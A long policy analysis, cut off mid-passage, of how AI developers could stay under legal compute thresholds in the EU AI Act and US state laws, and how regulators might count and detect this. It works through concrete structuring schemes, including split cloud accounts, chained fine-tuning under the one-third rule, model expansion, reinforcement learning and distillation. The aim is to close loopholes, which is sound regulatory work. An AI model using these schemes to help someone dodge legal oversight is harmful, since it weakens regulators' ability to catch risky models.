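# Evasion of compute-based AI thresholds and how to detect it

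## What compute thresholds measure and how a training run can escape them

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which an AI model, or the company that trained it, becomes subject to legal duties such as notifying a regulator, testing for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents. The European Union sets the threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). California sets it at 10^26, as will New York from January 2027. Lawmakers chose to measure computation because a developer can work out the amount before training starts, whereas nobody can tell from its design how dangerous a model will be. But a numerical threshold also gives developers a reason to stay below it, or appear to, while still producing much the same model.

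### Training compute and two ways to estimate it

An AI model of the kind these laws cover is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, a program feeds the model data and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. This takes arithmetic, mostly on decimal numbers. One such operation is called a floating-point operation (FLOP), and a model's training compute is the number of operations used to train it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, in operations per second, corresponds to the car's speed.

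For language models, the developer's own plans give one estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments a program cuts text into before the model processes it. The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Running a finished model without training it takes only the first two, or about a third of the total. When one model writes text to train another, the writing therefore takes about two operations per parameter per token and the training takes about six. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the active ones.

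The hardware gives the other estimate:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. In large runs it is often around 40%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second and performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. That figure assumes the chip always runs at its peak. At 40% utilisation, it would perform about 7.5 × 10^19.

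The two methods can be compared on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, because Meta published the inputs to both. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta also reported 30.84 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100, which peaks at about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit number format. Converting the hours to seconds and assuming 40% utilisation gives 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Both estimates are well above the European threshold and well below the American one. They differ by about 16%, which is unsurprising because the utilisation is a guess and chip hours can include work that crashed and had to be restarted. Assuming the wrong number format would cause a larger error, since an H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers.

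When Heim and Koessler wrote, there was no standard method for measuring training compute. They thought the details were not critical because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold every year, which would soon outweigh any ambiguity in measurement. That reasoning works for sorting models into large and small, but it works less well for a developer who both aims for and reports 9 × 10^25 FLOP, because a 16% discrepancy then decides whether the law applies.

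The two formulas also depend on different people's records. The developer knows the number of parameters and tokens, while a cloud company that rents out the chips knows how many it supplied and for how long. The cloud company can therefore estimate total compute without seeing the model or the data. An outside check on a developer's figure will usually start with the hardware records, and it works only if somebody can see all of the hardware.

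### Why laws start from training compute

Heim and Koessler begin their case for the measure with scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction errors shrink as its training compute grows. Smaller errors tend to bring wider abilities, which raise the stakes of both misuse and ordinary failure, since more people come to rely on the model. But compute is only loosely related to ability. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, errors fall smoothly but practical skills sometimes arrive in jumps. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly add or multiply, for example, and arithmetic appeared abruptly at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Either way, a lawmaker can use compute to guess roughly how able a model will be, but not which abilities it will have.

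Heim and Koessler concede that other measures track risk more closely, such as capability tests and effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. But these are hard to obtain. Capabilities can't be tested until there is a model, which is too late for a rule meant to apply during development. Training compute is easy to calculate and available in advance, and outsiders can verify it. It also rises with the cost of a run, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

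They therefore propose using the threshold only as a first filter. Crossing it should bring a model to the regulator's attention and oblige its developer to spend money on understanding the risks. Evaluations of the model should then determine which safeguards it needs. Their proposal would also allow precautionary safeguards as soon as a model crosses the threshold, provided that the regulator can lift them if they prove unnecessary.

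That design makes evasion serious, because a dangerous model that falls below the threshold is not evaluated and no later step corrects the mistake. If the filter catches a harmless model, by contrast, the evaluation that follows can clear it.

The hardware formula gives a rough cost for crossing each threshold. At 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100 hours. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per hour, that costs about $18 million, and a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $180 million. These estimates exclude staff, data and failed experiments.

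It is harder to establish how many models exceed the thresholds, because developers seldom publish their training compute and outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of models, had identified more than 30 above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and the number has grown since. Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), forecast 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, including 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP. If this forecast is right, the European threshold of 10^25 will soon cover many models, and the American threshold of 10^26 a smaller but fast-growing number.

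### The thresholds in law in December 2026

The European rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The AI Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the day the model meets this condition or the day the provider learns that it will. For the first year, the Commission could not fine providers that failed to do so. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

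The EU amended the AI Act in May 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated on 21 October 2026, gives missing technical standards and unfinished national governance as reasons for the amendment. Neither concerns the compute threshold, so the amendment seems unlikely to have changed it. But the Commission can also change the threshold by delegated act, without new legislation, so an enforcer should take the figure from the current consolidated text.

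The US threshold of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on taking office in 2025. California adopted the same figure in a statute, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. Its definitions, reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, cover any developer who has begun training a model and "has used, or intends to use" more than that amount, so the law can apply to a developer from the first day of a run. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended version, set out in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), closely follows California's law.

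Illinois is the third state with a frontier model law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes the bill's passage as part of a burst of American lawmaking in 2026. The law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The three state laws are similar, but a compliance officer should take the Illinois compute figure from the enacted text rather than assume it matches the others.

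At the federal level there is only a bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by Representative Jay Obernolte. According to the bill's page on LegiScan, a legislation tracker, he introduced it on 23 July 2026, the introduced text is the latest version, and the last action was referral to committee, so the bill's figure remains 10^26.

| Rule | Line (operations) | Status, December 2026 | Who must report what, and when | Source |
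|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Providers notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | Heim and Koessler; Stan |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | Developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Counsel Stack; Davis Wright Tremaine |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | All developers publish a report by the time they release a model and report incidents within 72 hours; large ones also file a disclosure statement before developing a model in the state and send risk summaries every three months | Davis Wright Tremaine |
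| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked | Companies told the government of current and planned training, security measures and the results of adversarial tests | Heim and Koessler |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Bill in committee | All developers publish a report by the time they release a model and report incidents within 72 hours; large ones also register and send risk summaries every three months | U.S. House of Representatives |

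The federal bill's definition of a developer leaves out the Californian statute's words about intention, and the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, takes the duties to begin on the day a developer crosses the threshold, whatever its revenue. A company halfway through its first such run could argue that it has no duties yet. The bill also contains a faulty cross-reference. The clause that lets the regulator raise the compute figure points to "subsection (l) of section 2", but the definitions in that section are numbered, and the figure is in paragraph 12.

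South Korea may belong in the table too. The US International Trade Administration lists training compute above 10^26 among the criteria for extra duties under the country's AI law, and the law firm ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* says the duties apply only to models that meet all of the criteria. However, Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026) reports that the signed decree omits the safety provisions the government announced while drafting it. Because these accounts conflict, only the Korean text of the decree can settle whether the threshold is binding.

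### Model thresholds and cluster thresholds

ZwillGen gives the Korean figure as 10^26 operations "per second", which must be a mistake, because no computer comes near that speed. The mistake is easy to make because another kind of rule, the cluster threshold, does use speed. A cluster threshold requires the owner of a group of connected AI chips to register it if it exceeds a certain size, whatever the chips are for. Executive Order 14110 had one alongside its model threshold. It required companies to report any cluster in a single data centre, joined by fast networking, with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips.

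The cluster threshold and the training threshold cover different activities. Under the order, a company would have had to report a huge cluster even if it used it only to answer customers' questions. The owner of a cluster half the reportable size would not have had to report it, but at 40% utilisation that cluster performs 2 × 10^19 operations per second and could train a model to the 10^26-operation training threshold in 58 days.

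The ways to evade cluster and model thresholds therefore differ. Dividing the hardware among several buildings can bring each building under a cluster threshold, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations used to train the model. A model threshold applies wherever the chips are, but nobody can observe the total number of operations directly. A regulator has to rely on the developer's report or reconstruct the total from hardware records that many different parties may hold.

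### Three meanings of evasion

Writers on compute thresholds use "evasion" for three situations that call for different responses.

One way to escape a threshold is concealment. The training run exceeds the threshold and the law covers it, but the developer hides the run or understates how much compute it used. This is a plain violation, but it is hard to prove because an enforcer must find the computation, attribute it to one developer and add it up.

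A developer can also escape a threshold by arrangement, which means organising the work so that the law, as written, does not apply to it, for example by building on a model that someone else trained. Tax lawyers would call this avoidance. Better detection does not help, because there may be nothing hidden to detect. The remedy is to define what counts towards the total and whose computation a court may add together. "Compute structuring" means splitting or altering computing jobs so that none of them triggers a rule, and it covers both concealment and arrangement. A developer who splits a job among several accounts may be breaking the law or complying with it, depending on whether the law requires the pieces to be added together.

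Coverage can also shrink without anybody trying to escape. As training methods improve, runs below the threshold can produce abilities that once required runs above it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that pace, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two and a half years. Heim and Koessler describe this as gradual progress "rather than an active circumvention", and it would be odd to punish a company for it. The remedy is to revise the threshold or add other tests. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let the regulator only raise the compute threshold, although the regulator would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when doing so.

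Heim and Koessler count resistance to circumvention among the merits of training compute, because a developer who uses less of it will generally get a weaker and so less risky model. This is correct if the design and training method stay the same, and it covers the developer who simply trains less. It offers no protection against concealment, because a developer who hides compute still uses all of it. It helps only partly against arrangement, because a developer who starts from another company's model gains abilities that its own computation did not produce.

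### Five routes under the line, and who would take them

Published research discusses five main routes:

- A developer can rent chips through several cloud accounts or several providers, so that each provider sees only a modest job.
- It can spread a run over many small sites that work alone for long stretches and exchange updates only occasionally, which is known as low-communication training.
- It can fine-tune an existing model, meaning that it trains the model further and adds a little computation to the large amount that somebody else spent.
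- It can distil a stronger model, training a smaller "student" on the outputs of this "teacher".
- It can train more efficiently, and reach the same abilities with fewer operations.

Which of these methods is plausible depends on what the developer has to lose. Under the American rules in the table, a firm that wants to avoid paperwork faces reports, some publicity and, in New York, fines that start at $1 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $180 million in chip time, so the firm has little reason to slow it down, and even less to lie to its cloud provider. Fine-tuning, distillation and efficient training are more plausible, because firms already do all three for commercial reasons and get the legal benefit without extra effort. The European penalties change these incentives somewhat. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, a 3% fine is €300 million, which gives it as much reason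 to stay outside the Act's scope as to comply if the Act applies.

A firm would have more reason to hide a training run if the run were banned. None of the rules in the table bans training a model, whatever its size, but there are proposals for an international agreement that would, with limits as low as 10^24 FLOP. A firm caught training above the limit would lose the whole project, so it would accept a slower and more expensive run, using split accounts and scattered sites, to stay hidden.

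A state has the most options for evading a threshold. It can build its own data centres, buy chips through companies it controls, and order everyone involved to keep quiet. Cloud providers' customer identity checks won't detect a government that uses its own data centres. To find such a run, other countries would have to look for the chips, the buildings and the electricity supply.

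## Counting fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and run-time computation

Anyone who applies a compute threshold must first decide which operations count towards a model's total. Most models go through several rounds of training before release, and some pass through several companies. Developers first pre-train a model in a long run on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on smaller, selected data sets. Many also add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a law counts only pre-training, or only one company's share, a developer can stay below the threshold by moving computation to a stage or company that the law leaves out.

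### What the European Commission counts

The AI Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative" amount of computation. A recital, one of the explanatory notes before the Act's articles, lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what counts. The detailed counting rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

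The July 2025 version of the guidelines appears to be current. A law firm's note, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), dates them to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. But the content it describes matches the 2025 text, and the Commission's publication page gives 18 July 2025, so the 2026 dates seem more likely to be mistakes than evidence of a new edition. It is still worth checking the Commission's page before relying on a particular paragraph.

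As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes every operation that goes directly into updating the parameters, and the work of generating private synthetic data. A provider that merges several models, or starts from parameters that already exist, should add the computation that produced those parameters. Providers may leave out:

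- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), because they only diagnose
- research that helps only through what the staff learn from it, including failed experiments whose results the provider discards
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score another model's answers during reinforcement learning
- the training of a teacher model used in distillation, and the generation of synthetic data that anyone can obtain
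- the repetition of intermediate calculations to save memory

These exclusions make it harder for an outsider to estimate the legal total. A cloud company's records show how many chips a customer used, but not whether a given job was pre-training, an evaluation or a failed experiment. An estimate based on hardware use is therefore closer to an upper limit than to the legal total, and the amount to subtract depends on how the developer labels its jobs. An inspector can check many of those labels by tracing each job's outputs. If a supposed experiment produced parameters or training data that ended up in the finished model, its computation counts. This check requires access to the developer's internal records but no new technology. It doesn't help with reward models, which the annex excludes even when they are large and contribute a great deal to the finished model.

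Providers may estimate the total by any method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may thus have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The same is possible for any honest report above about 7.7 × 10^24. The guidelines don't require everyone in that range to notify, but they do call for providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, and an enforcer would have good reason to ask for those documents. A notification must give the total to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it. Operations count equally in every number format, so training on 8-bit numbers doesn't reduce a developer's total.

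A provider also can't restart the count by giving a later version a new name. In the Commission's view, everything the provider does to a model from the start of the large pre-training run, or has others do on its behalf, belongs to the same model, both before and after release. The provider should estimate the total computation before pre-training starts and keep monitoring it for as long as the model is in use.

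The recital refers to methods meant to improve the model "prior to deployment". A provider that crossed the threshold only through training after release could therefore argue that the Act doesn't count that training, whatever the guidelines advise, and a court would have to decide.

### The one-third rule for outside firms

When another company modifies the model, the Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It takes the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as a sign of such a change.

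Suppose that firm A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes its parameters. Firm B, acting independently, trains the model further with 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the European threshold. But B would become a provider only if it used a third of A's compute, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and it has stayed just below that. A's own model is below the threshold, and A isn't responsible for what B did, so neither firm has to notify the Commission. If A had done the extra training itself, both amounts would have counted towards one model and A would have had to notify.

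If B had used slightly more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP, it would have become the provider of the modified model. The annex's rule on existing parameters would then seem to add A's computation to B's, and B would have had to notify. A small change in B's computation therefore determines whether the combined model has a responsible provider.

B's position also depends on whether it knows A's training compute. If A hasn't disclosed the figure and B can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed limit. For an original model that poses systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22; 10^23 is the level at which the Commission generally starts to regard a model as general-purpose. B's training used almost ninety times this lower limit. Firms that build on other people's models therefore have a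 legal reason to prefer models with published compute figures.

The rule lets firms make larger modifications to larger models without becoming their providers. For example, an outsider could add almost 2 × 10^25 FLOP to a model that took 6 × 10^25, which is nearly twice the amount that would trigger duties for somebody training from scratch. The European Commission chose a relative limit because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more computation than training a small one, and it didn't want to penalise people who modify small models. It also describes the rule as forward-looking, since few modifications were big enough to meet it in 2025. In its published answers to common questions, the Commission says modifiers will become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

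A series of modifications can raise the total much further. If four independent firms modify A's model in turn, each adding just under a third of all the compute used so far, the total grows by a factor of about 3.2, or (4/3)^4, to 2.8 × 10^25. If each firm had to measure its share against A's original run instead, the total would still reach 2.1 × 10^25. The guidelines don't say which comparison applies, or whether repeated modifications by one outsider count as a single modification.

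In the larger case, at the rental prices assumed earlier, the four firms would together spend about $35 million on chips, the same as one firm doing all of the extra training. The chain requires four firms that are really independent of A and of each other, because work done on A's behalf counts towards A's total. The Commission decides this case by case and regards control over the model's parameters as an important sign. If B could train the model only through A's servers, for instance, A might still count as the one modifying it.

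One third is only an indicative criterion, so the Commission can find that a smaller modification changed the model significantly and treat the modifier as a provider. It can also designate a model as posing systemic risk regardless of its compute. But either step requires the Commission to learn about the modification, and a firm that believes it isn't a provider has no reason to report it.

Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter arguing that this isn't enough, because the strictest duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories, who include several policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament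 and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use.

### The American wording

The American texts have no fraction. Under SB 53, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, the total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), is almost identical, but has "other substantial modification" in place of "other material modifications". "Substantial" may mean something larger than "material", though neither text defines the term it uses. Since "other" implies that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are examples of such modifications, a court might also disregard a trivial amount of either.

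The two texts differ more in how they define the developer. If the earlier example were ten times larger, A would use 9 × 10^25 FLOP and B would add 2.9 × 10^25. The combined model would pass the American threshold of 10^26, and neither text requires one company to do both the original run and the later modification. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that person "has used, or intends to use", and neither A nor B would use 10^26 FLOP alone. On the plainest reading, neither company would be a frontier developer under California law, even though the model would be a frontier model.

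The federal bill lacks those words and covers an entity that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model using the specified amount of computing power. This makes it easier to argue that B is covered, but it could also catch people whom nobody wants to regulate. Under the bill's arithmetic, a student who spends an afternoon fine-tuning a freely available model of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP has a model over the threshold. Congress could avoid both results by stating how much work on somebody else's model makes a firm its developer.

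SB 53 adds up the revenue of a developer's affiliates to decide whether the developer is "large", but its definition of a frontier developer does not say to add up their computation. If A and B were subsidiaries of one parent, each could claim to have stayed below 10^26 operations. A court might well treat them as one developer, but the statute would be clearer if it combined affiliates' computation as it does their revenue.

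### A limit of 15%

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, proposed that regulators ignore fine-tuning up to 15% of the original training compute, about half the Commission's limit, and count it above that, whether it was done all at once or in stages. They were writing about the Biden executive order, which didn't make clear whether fine-tuning counted.

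Pistillo and Villalobos had a practical reason not to count everything. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. At the end of 2024, the website Hugging Face, where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. A regulator couldn't follow them all, and most don't give a model new general abilities. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore looked for the smallest amount of training that would make a detectable difference.

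They took their estimate from the Chinchilla scaling law, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2022. It relates a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, to its parameters and data. Pistillo and Villalobos put the random variation in the loss at about 1%, so a fall of about 2% would show with 95% confidence that training had improved the model. They assumed that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. If x is the extra compute as a share of the original, then:

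(1 + x)^(−0.15) = 0.98

1 + x = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

The extra compute is thus 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%.

The calculation is flawed because only part of the loss in the Chinchilla law shrinks with more training. The rest is a fixed floor, which exists because text is never fully predictable. The part above the floor scales with compute to the power of about −0.15. For the Chinchilla model itself, the law gives a loss of about 1.94, of which 1.69 is the floor. A 2% fall in the total is about 0.04, or 16% of the part that can shrink, and would take roughly three times the original compute. If a 2% fall in total loss is the right test, 15% more compute falls well short of it, and the 15% limit is better understood as a convenient cut-off than as the point where new abilities become measurable.

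A limit based on average loss can also miss a large improvement at one task, because the average may hardly change. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a fine-tuning method called UL2R that drastically improved results on various tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the compute used for pre-training. They also plot test scores for three families of fine-tuned models, including Minerva, which Google trained further on mathematics. Fine-tuning had a significant effect on the scores, particularly in narrow tasks. All this fine-tuning took less than 10% of the original compute, so a 15% rule would not have counted it.

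A regulator may care most about a narrow ability, such as skill at finding software vulnerabilities. A percentage limit on fine-tuning compute would have to be under 1% to catch the improvements that need the least compute, and it would then also catch many harmless models. Such a limit can identify a firm that is largely retraining a model under the name of fine-tuning, but not a small amount of training that adds a dangerous skill.

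Pistillo and Villalobos also describe the approach of SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It set an absolute limit, covering anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, to fine-tune a model, but only if the model was already over 10^26 FLOP before the fine-tuning. The table applies each approach to the two firms, with A at 90% of the relevant threshold and B adding 29%.

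| Approach | Which later training counts | Result for firm B |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | All work by the original provider; an outsider's work if it exceeds about a third of the original | No duties, unless the Commission finds a significant change |
| SB 53 | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material" modifications | The model is covered, but B probably isn't a frontier developer |
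| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The same, with "substantial" in place of "material" | Arguably covered |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, applied to a model already over the threshold | Not covered |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | Everything, once it exceeds 15% of the original | Covered |

The 15% rule is stricter than the Commission's towards B, but more lenient towards A. A developer that pre-trained a model with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tuned it with 1.4 × 10^25 would exceed SB 53's threshold, but under the 15% rule the fine-tuning wouldn't count. A lawmaker could combine the two approaches by counting everything the original developer does and applying a percentage only to outsiders. The words "in the aggregate" from Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal would also be worth keeping, because without them four successive modifications of just under 15% each could raise the total by about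 75% without any of them counting.

### Growing a small model into a larger one

A developer can also enlarge a small trained model, which is called model expansion. The developer adds new parameters to the existing ones and continues training. The bigger model learns faster than it would from scratch because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos collected experiments in which this reduced the computation needed by between 20% and 76%.

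Expanding a small model creates a counting problem if its original training and the later training are each below the threshold but together exceed it. The Commission's annex covers this case by requiring a provider that starts from existing parameters to count the computation used to produce them. SB 53 probably covers it too, as a material modification of an earlier model.

Adding the small model's training computation to the enlarged model's still gives a lower total than training from scratch. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the enlarged models needed about half the usual computation, and the small model accounted for only 1% of the total. A developer that honestly counts everything might report 6 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that would have taken 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch.

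Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore lower the threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^25 in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in the EU. A more cautious regulator could use 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 to allow for savings of 76%. The evidence for these lower figures is weak. The 76% comes from DeiT-B, an image classifier, and the same method saved 39% on the language model BERT-Base and 60% on a small GPT model. All three are tiny compared with models near a legal threshold.

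A special threshold would also be hard to enforce. The regulator would have to show that the developer used expansion, which isn't visible in chip records, and then explain why this way of saving computation lowers the threshold when others don't. Expansion by an outside firm is easier to deal with, because the extra training will often exceed a third of the computation used to train the small model.

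### Reinforcement learning

Lawmakers set the current thresholds when pre-training made up nearly all of a model's training computation. In 2025, Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team estimated that its share was 90% to 99% at the time the EU drafted the AI Act. They also estimated that OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, added less than 10% to the computation used to pre-train GPT-4o, which they believed was its base model. For R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much computation as pre-training.

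Reinforcement learning was also growing much faster than pre-training. Epoch AI estimated that the computation used for reasoning training rose about tenfold every three to five months, against four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. At those rates, reasoning training would go from using a tenth as much computation as pre-training to using the same amount in roughly four to seven months. That growth can't have lasted much longer, because it would soon have required more chips than were available. But by the end of 2026, an enforcer shouldn't assume that pre-training accounts for most of the computation used to develop a leading model.

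All three legal texts count reinforcement learning by the original developer. If reinforcement learning now uses as much compute as pre-training, a developer that reports only pre-training omits half of its total, which would be a plain misstatement under these texts. Reinforcement learning compute is hard to measure because the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token fits it badly. A model generates many attempts, at about two operations per parameter per token, and may learn from only some of them. If it generates a trillion tokens and trains on a tenth of them, generation takes 2 trillion operations per parameter and training takes 0.6 trillion. A developer that counted only the training would report 23% of its reinforcement learning compute.

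The Commission's annex doesn't mention these attempts, but its general rule covers them because they contribute to the model's capabilities. However, that rule applies only to models with systemic risk and to deciding whether a model has systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, "training compute" means only the computation that contributes directly to parameter updates, and the one-third test uses the same definition. On a narrow reading, firm B could use 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP on updates to A's model, plus more than three times that amount on generating attempts, and still be under one third. On a broader reading, the attempts contribute directly because the program calculates the updates from them. The Commission could settle this by adding one sentence to the annex.

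The annex more clearly excludes the computation that trains a reward model. Epoch AI notes that a laboratory may generate millions of answers to build one, and that OpenAI's researchers partly credited reward models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The annex doesn't expressly exclude the computation that runs a reward model to score attempts, and a careful provider would include it.

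Even a perfect count of operations would not measure how much reinforcement learning improves a model per operation. R1-Zero's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%, partly because o1 reasoned for longer at run time. Still, Epoch AI judged that using the same computation for more pre-training would have changed GPT-4o's results very little.

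An outside firm, B, could buy this improvement for about $3 million in chip rental. That would pay for 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a fifth of the computation already used to train A's model and the same proportion as for R1-Zero. A fifth is above the 15% limit but well below one third, so the Commission's criterion wouldn't make B a provider. The gain would be smaller if A had already trained its model extensively with reinforcement learning, as developers of recent models usually do. The Commission's case for setting aside the one-third criterion would be strongest if B added reasoning training to a model that had none.

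### Computation at run time

Models trained to reason at length also use more computation each time somebody runs them. None of the thresholds counts this run-time computation. A user or developer can increase it by letting the model write out a longer chain of reasoning, or by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best answer.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that increasing run-time computation by a factor of 100 to 1,000 usually lets a developer use about 100 times less training compute for the same performance. By their estimate, the benefit then levels off except in mathematics and programming, where increasing run-time computation by a factor of 100,000 to a million can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The savings are probably larger in these fields because a program can often check the answers, so one correct attempt among thousands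 is enough. In one coding test, a thousandfold increase in run-time computation helped more than a hundredfold increase in training compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos measure these increases from a baseline. If a developer uses about 20 training tokens per parameter, close to the ratio the Chinchilla researchers found most efficient, training compute is 6 × 20, or 120, times the square of the number of parameters. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP then has about 90 billion parameters. Producing a token takes two operations per parameter, so the model's baseline is about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, which they round to 10^11.

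The paper recommends adding a training equivalent for any run-time computation above the baseline. In its example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10^15 operations at run time instead of 10^11. The paper counts this as a hundredfold increase in training compute, which brings the total to 10^26 FLOP, past the European threshold. It describes the step from 10^11 to 10^15 as three factors of ten when it is four, but the result is the same because the general benefit of more run-time computation levels off.

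A more serious problem is that the units don't match. Pistillo and Villalobos define run-time computation per request, but their baseline is roughly the computation needed for a single token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens from the same model takes about 2 × 10^14 operations, more than a thousand times the baseline. Read literally, the rule would push many ordinary chatbots over the threshold. A workable version would have to compare whole answers with whole answers and state how long a normal answer is.

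Enforcement would be difficult even then. A developer knows its training compute by the time it releases a model, but whoever runs the model chooses how much computation to use for each request. If the developer has published the parameters, it may never learn how much others use. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that a regulator would also have to monitor far more models, because hundreds had already passed 10^23 FLOP when they wrote.

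Cost limits who would use this route. Suppose a developer trains with 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26 and makes up the difference at run time. It saves almost all of the larger run's $180 million chip rental cost, but each answer takes 10 to 100 times as much computation as the larger model would need. By the same arithmetic as before, the added run-time cost cancels the saving after the equivalent of about half a trillion to six trillion tokens of answers. A popular chatbot service would reach that point, after which the smaller model would be more expensive overall. A group that wanted the model for a few hard problems, such as finding flaws in a particular piece of software, would use far fewer tokens.

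## Covering models distilled from larger ones

Distillation lets a developer benefit from another model's training without starting from its parameters. The student model has its own training run, so a law that counts only that run misses the computation that went into the teacher model. Developers mostly distil because small models are faster and cheaper to run. Epoch AI notes that Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a much larger one, Behemoth.

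### Matching probabilities and copying text

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Ordinary pre-training compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows in the text. In one form of distillation, the larger model (the teacher) processes the same text, and training also compares the smaller model's (the student's) probabilities with the teacher's. If a sentence begins "the doctor prescribed" and continues with "antibiotics", ordinary training rewards only that word. The teacher might give "antibiotics" 40%, "painkillers" 20% and "bananas" almost nothing, so the student learns more from the same sentence.

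If q is the teacher's probability for a token and p is the student's, the gap between the two models at one point in the text is:

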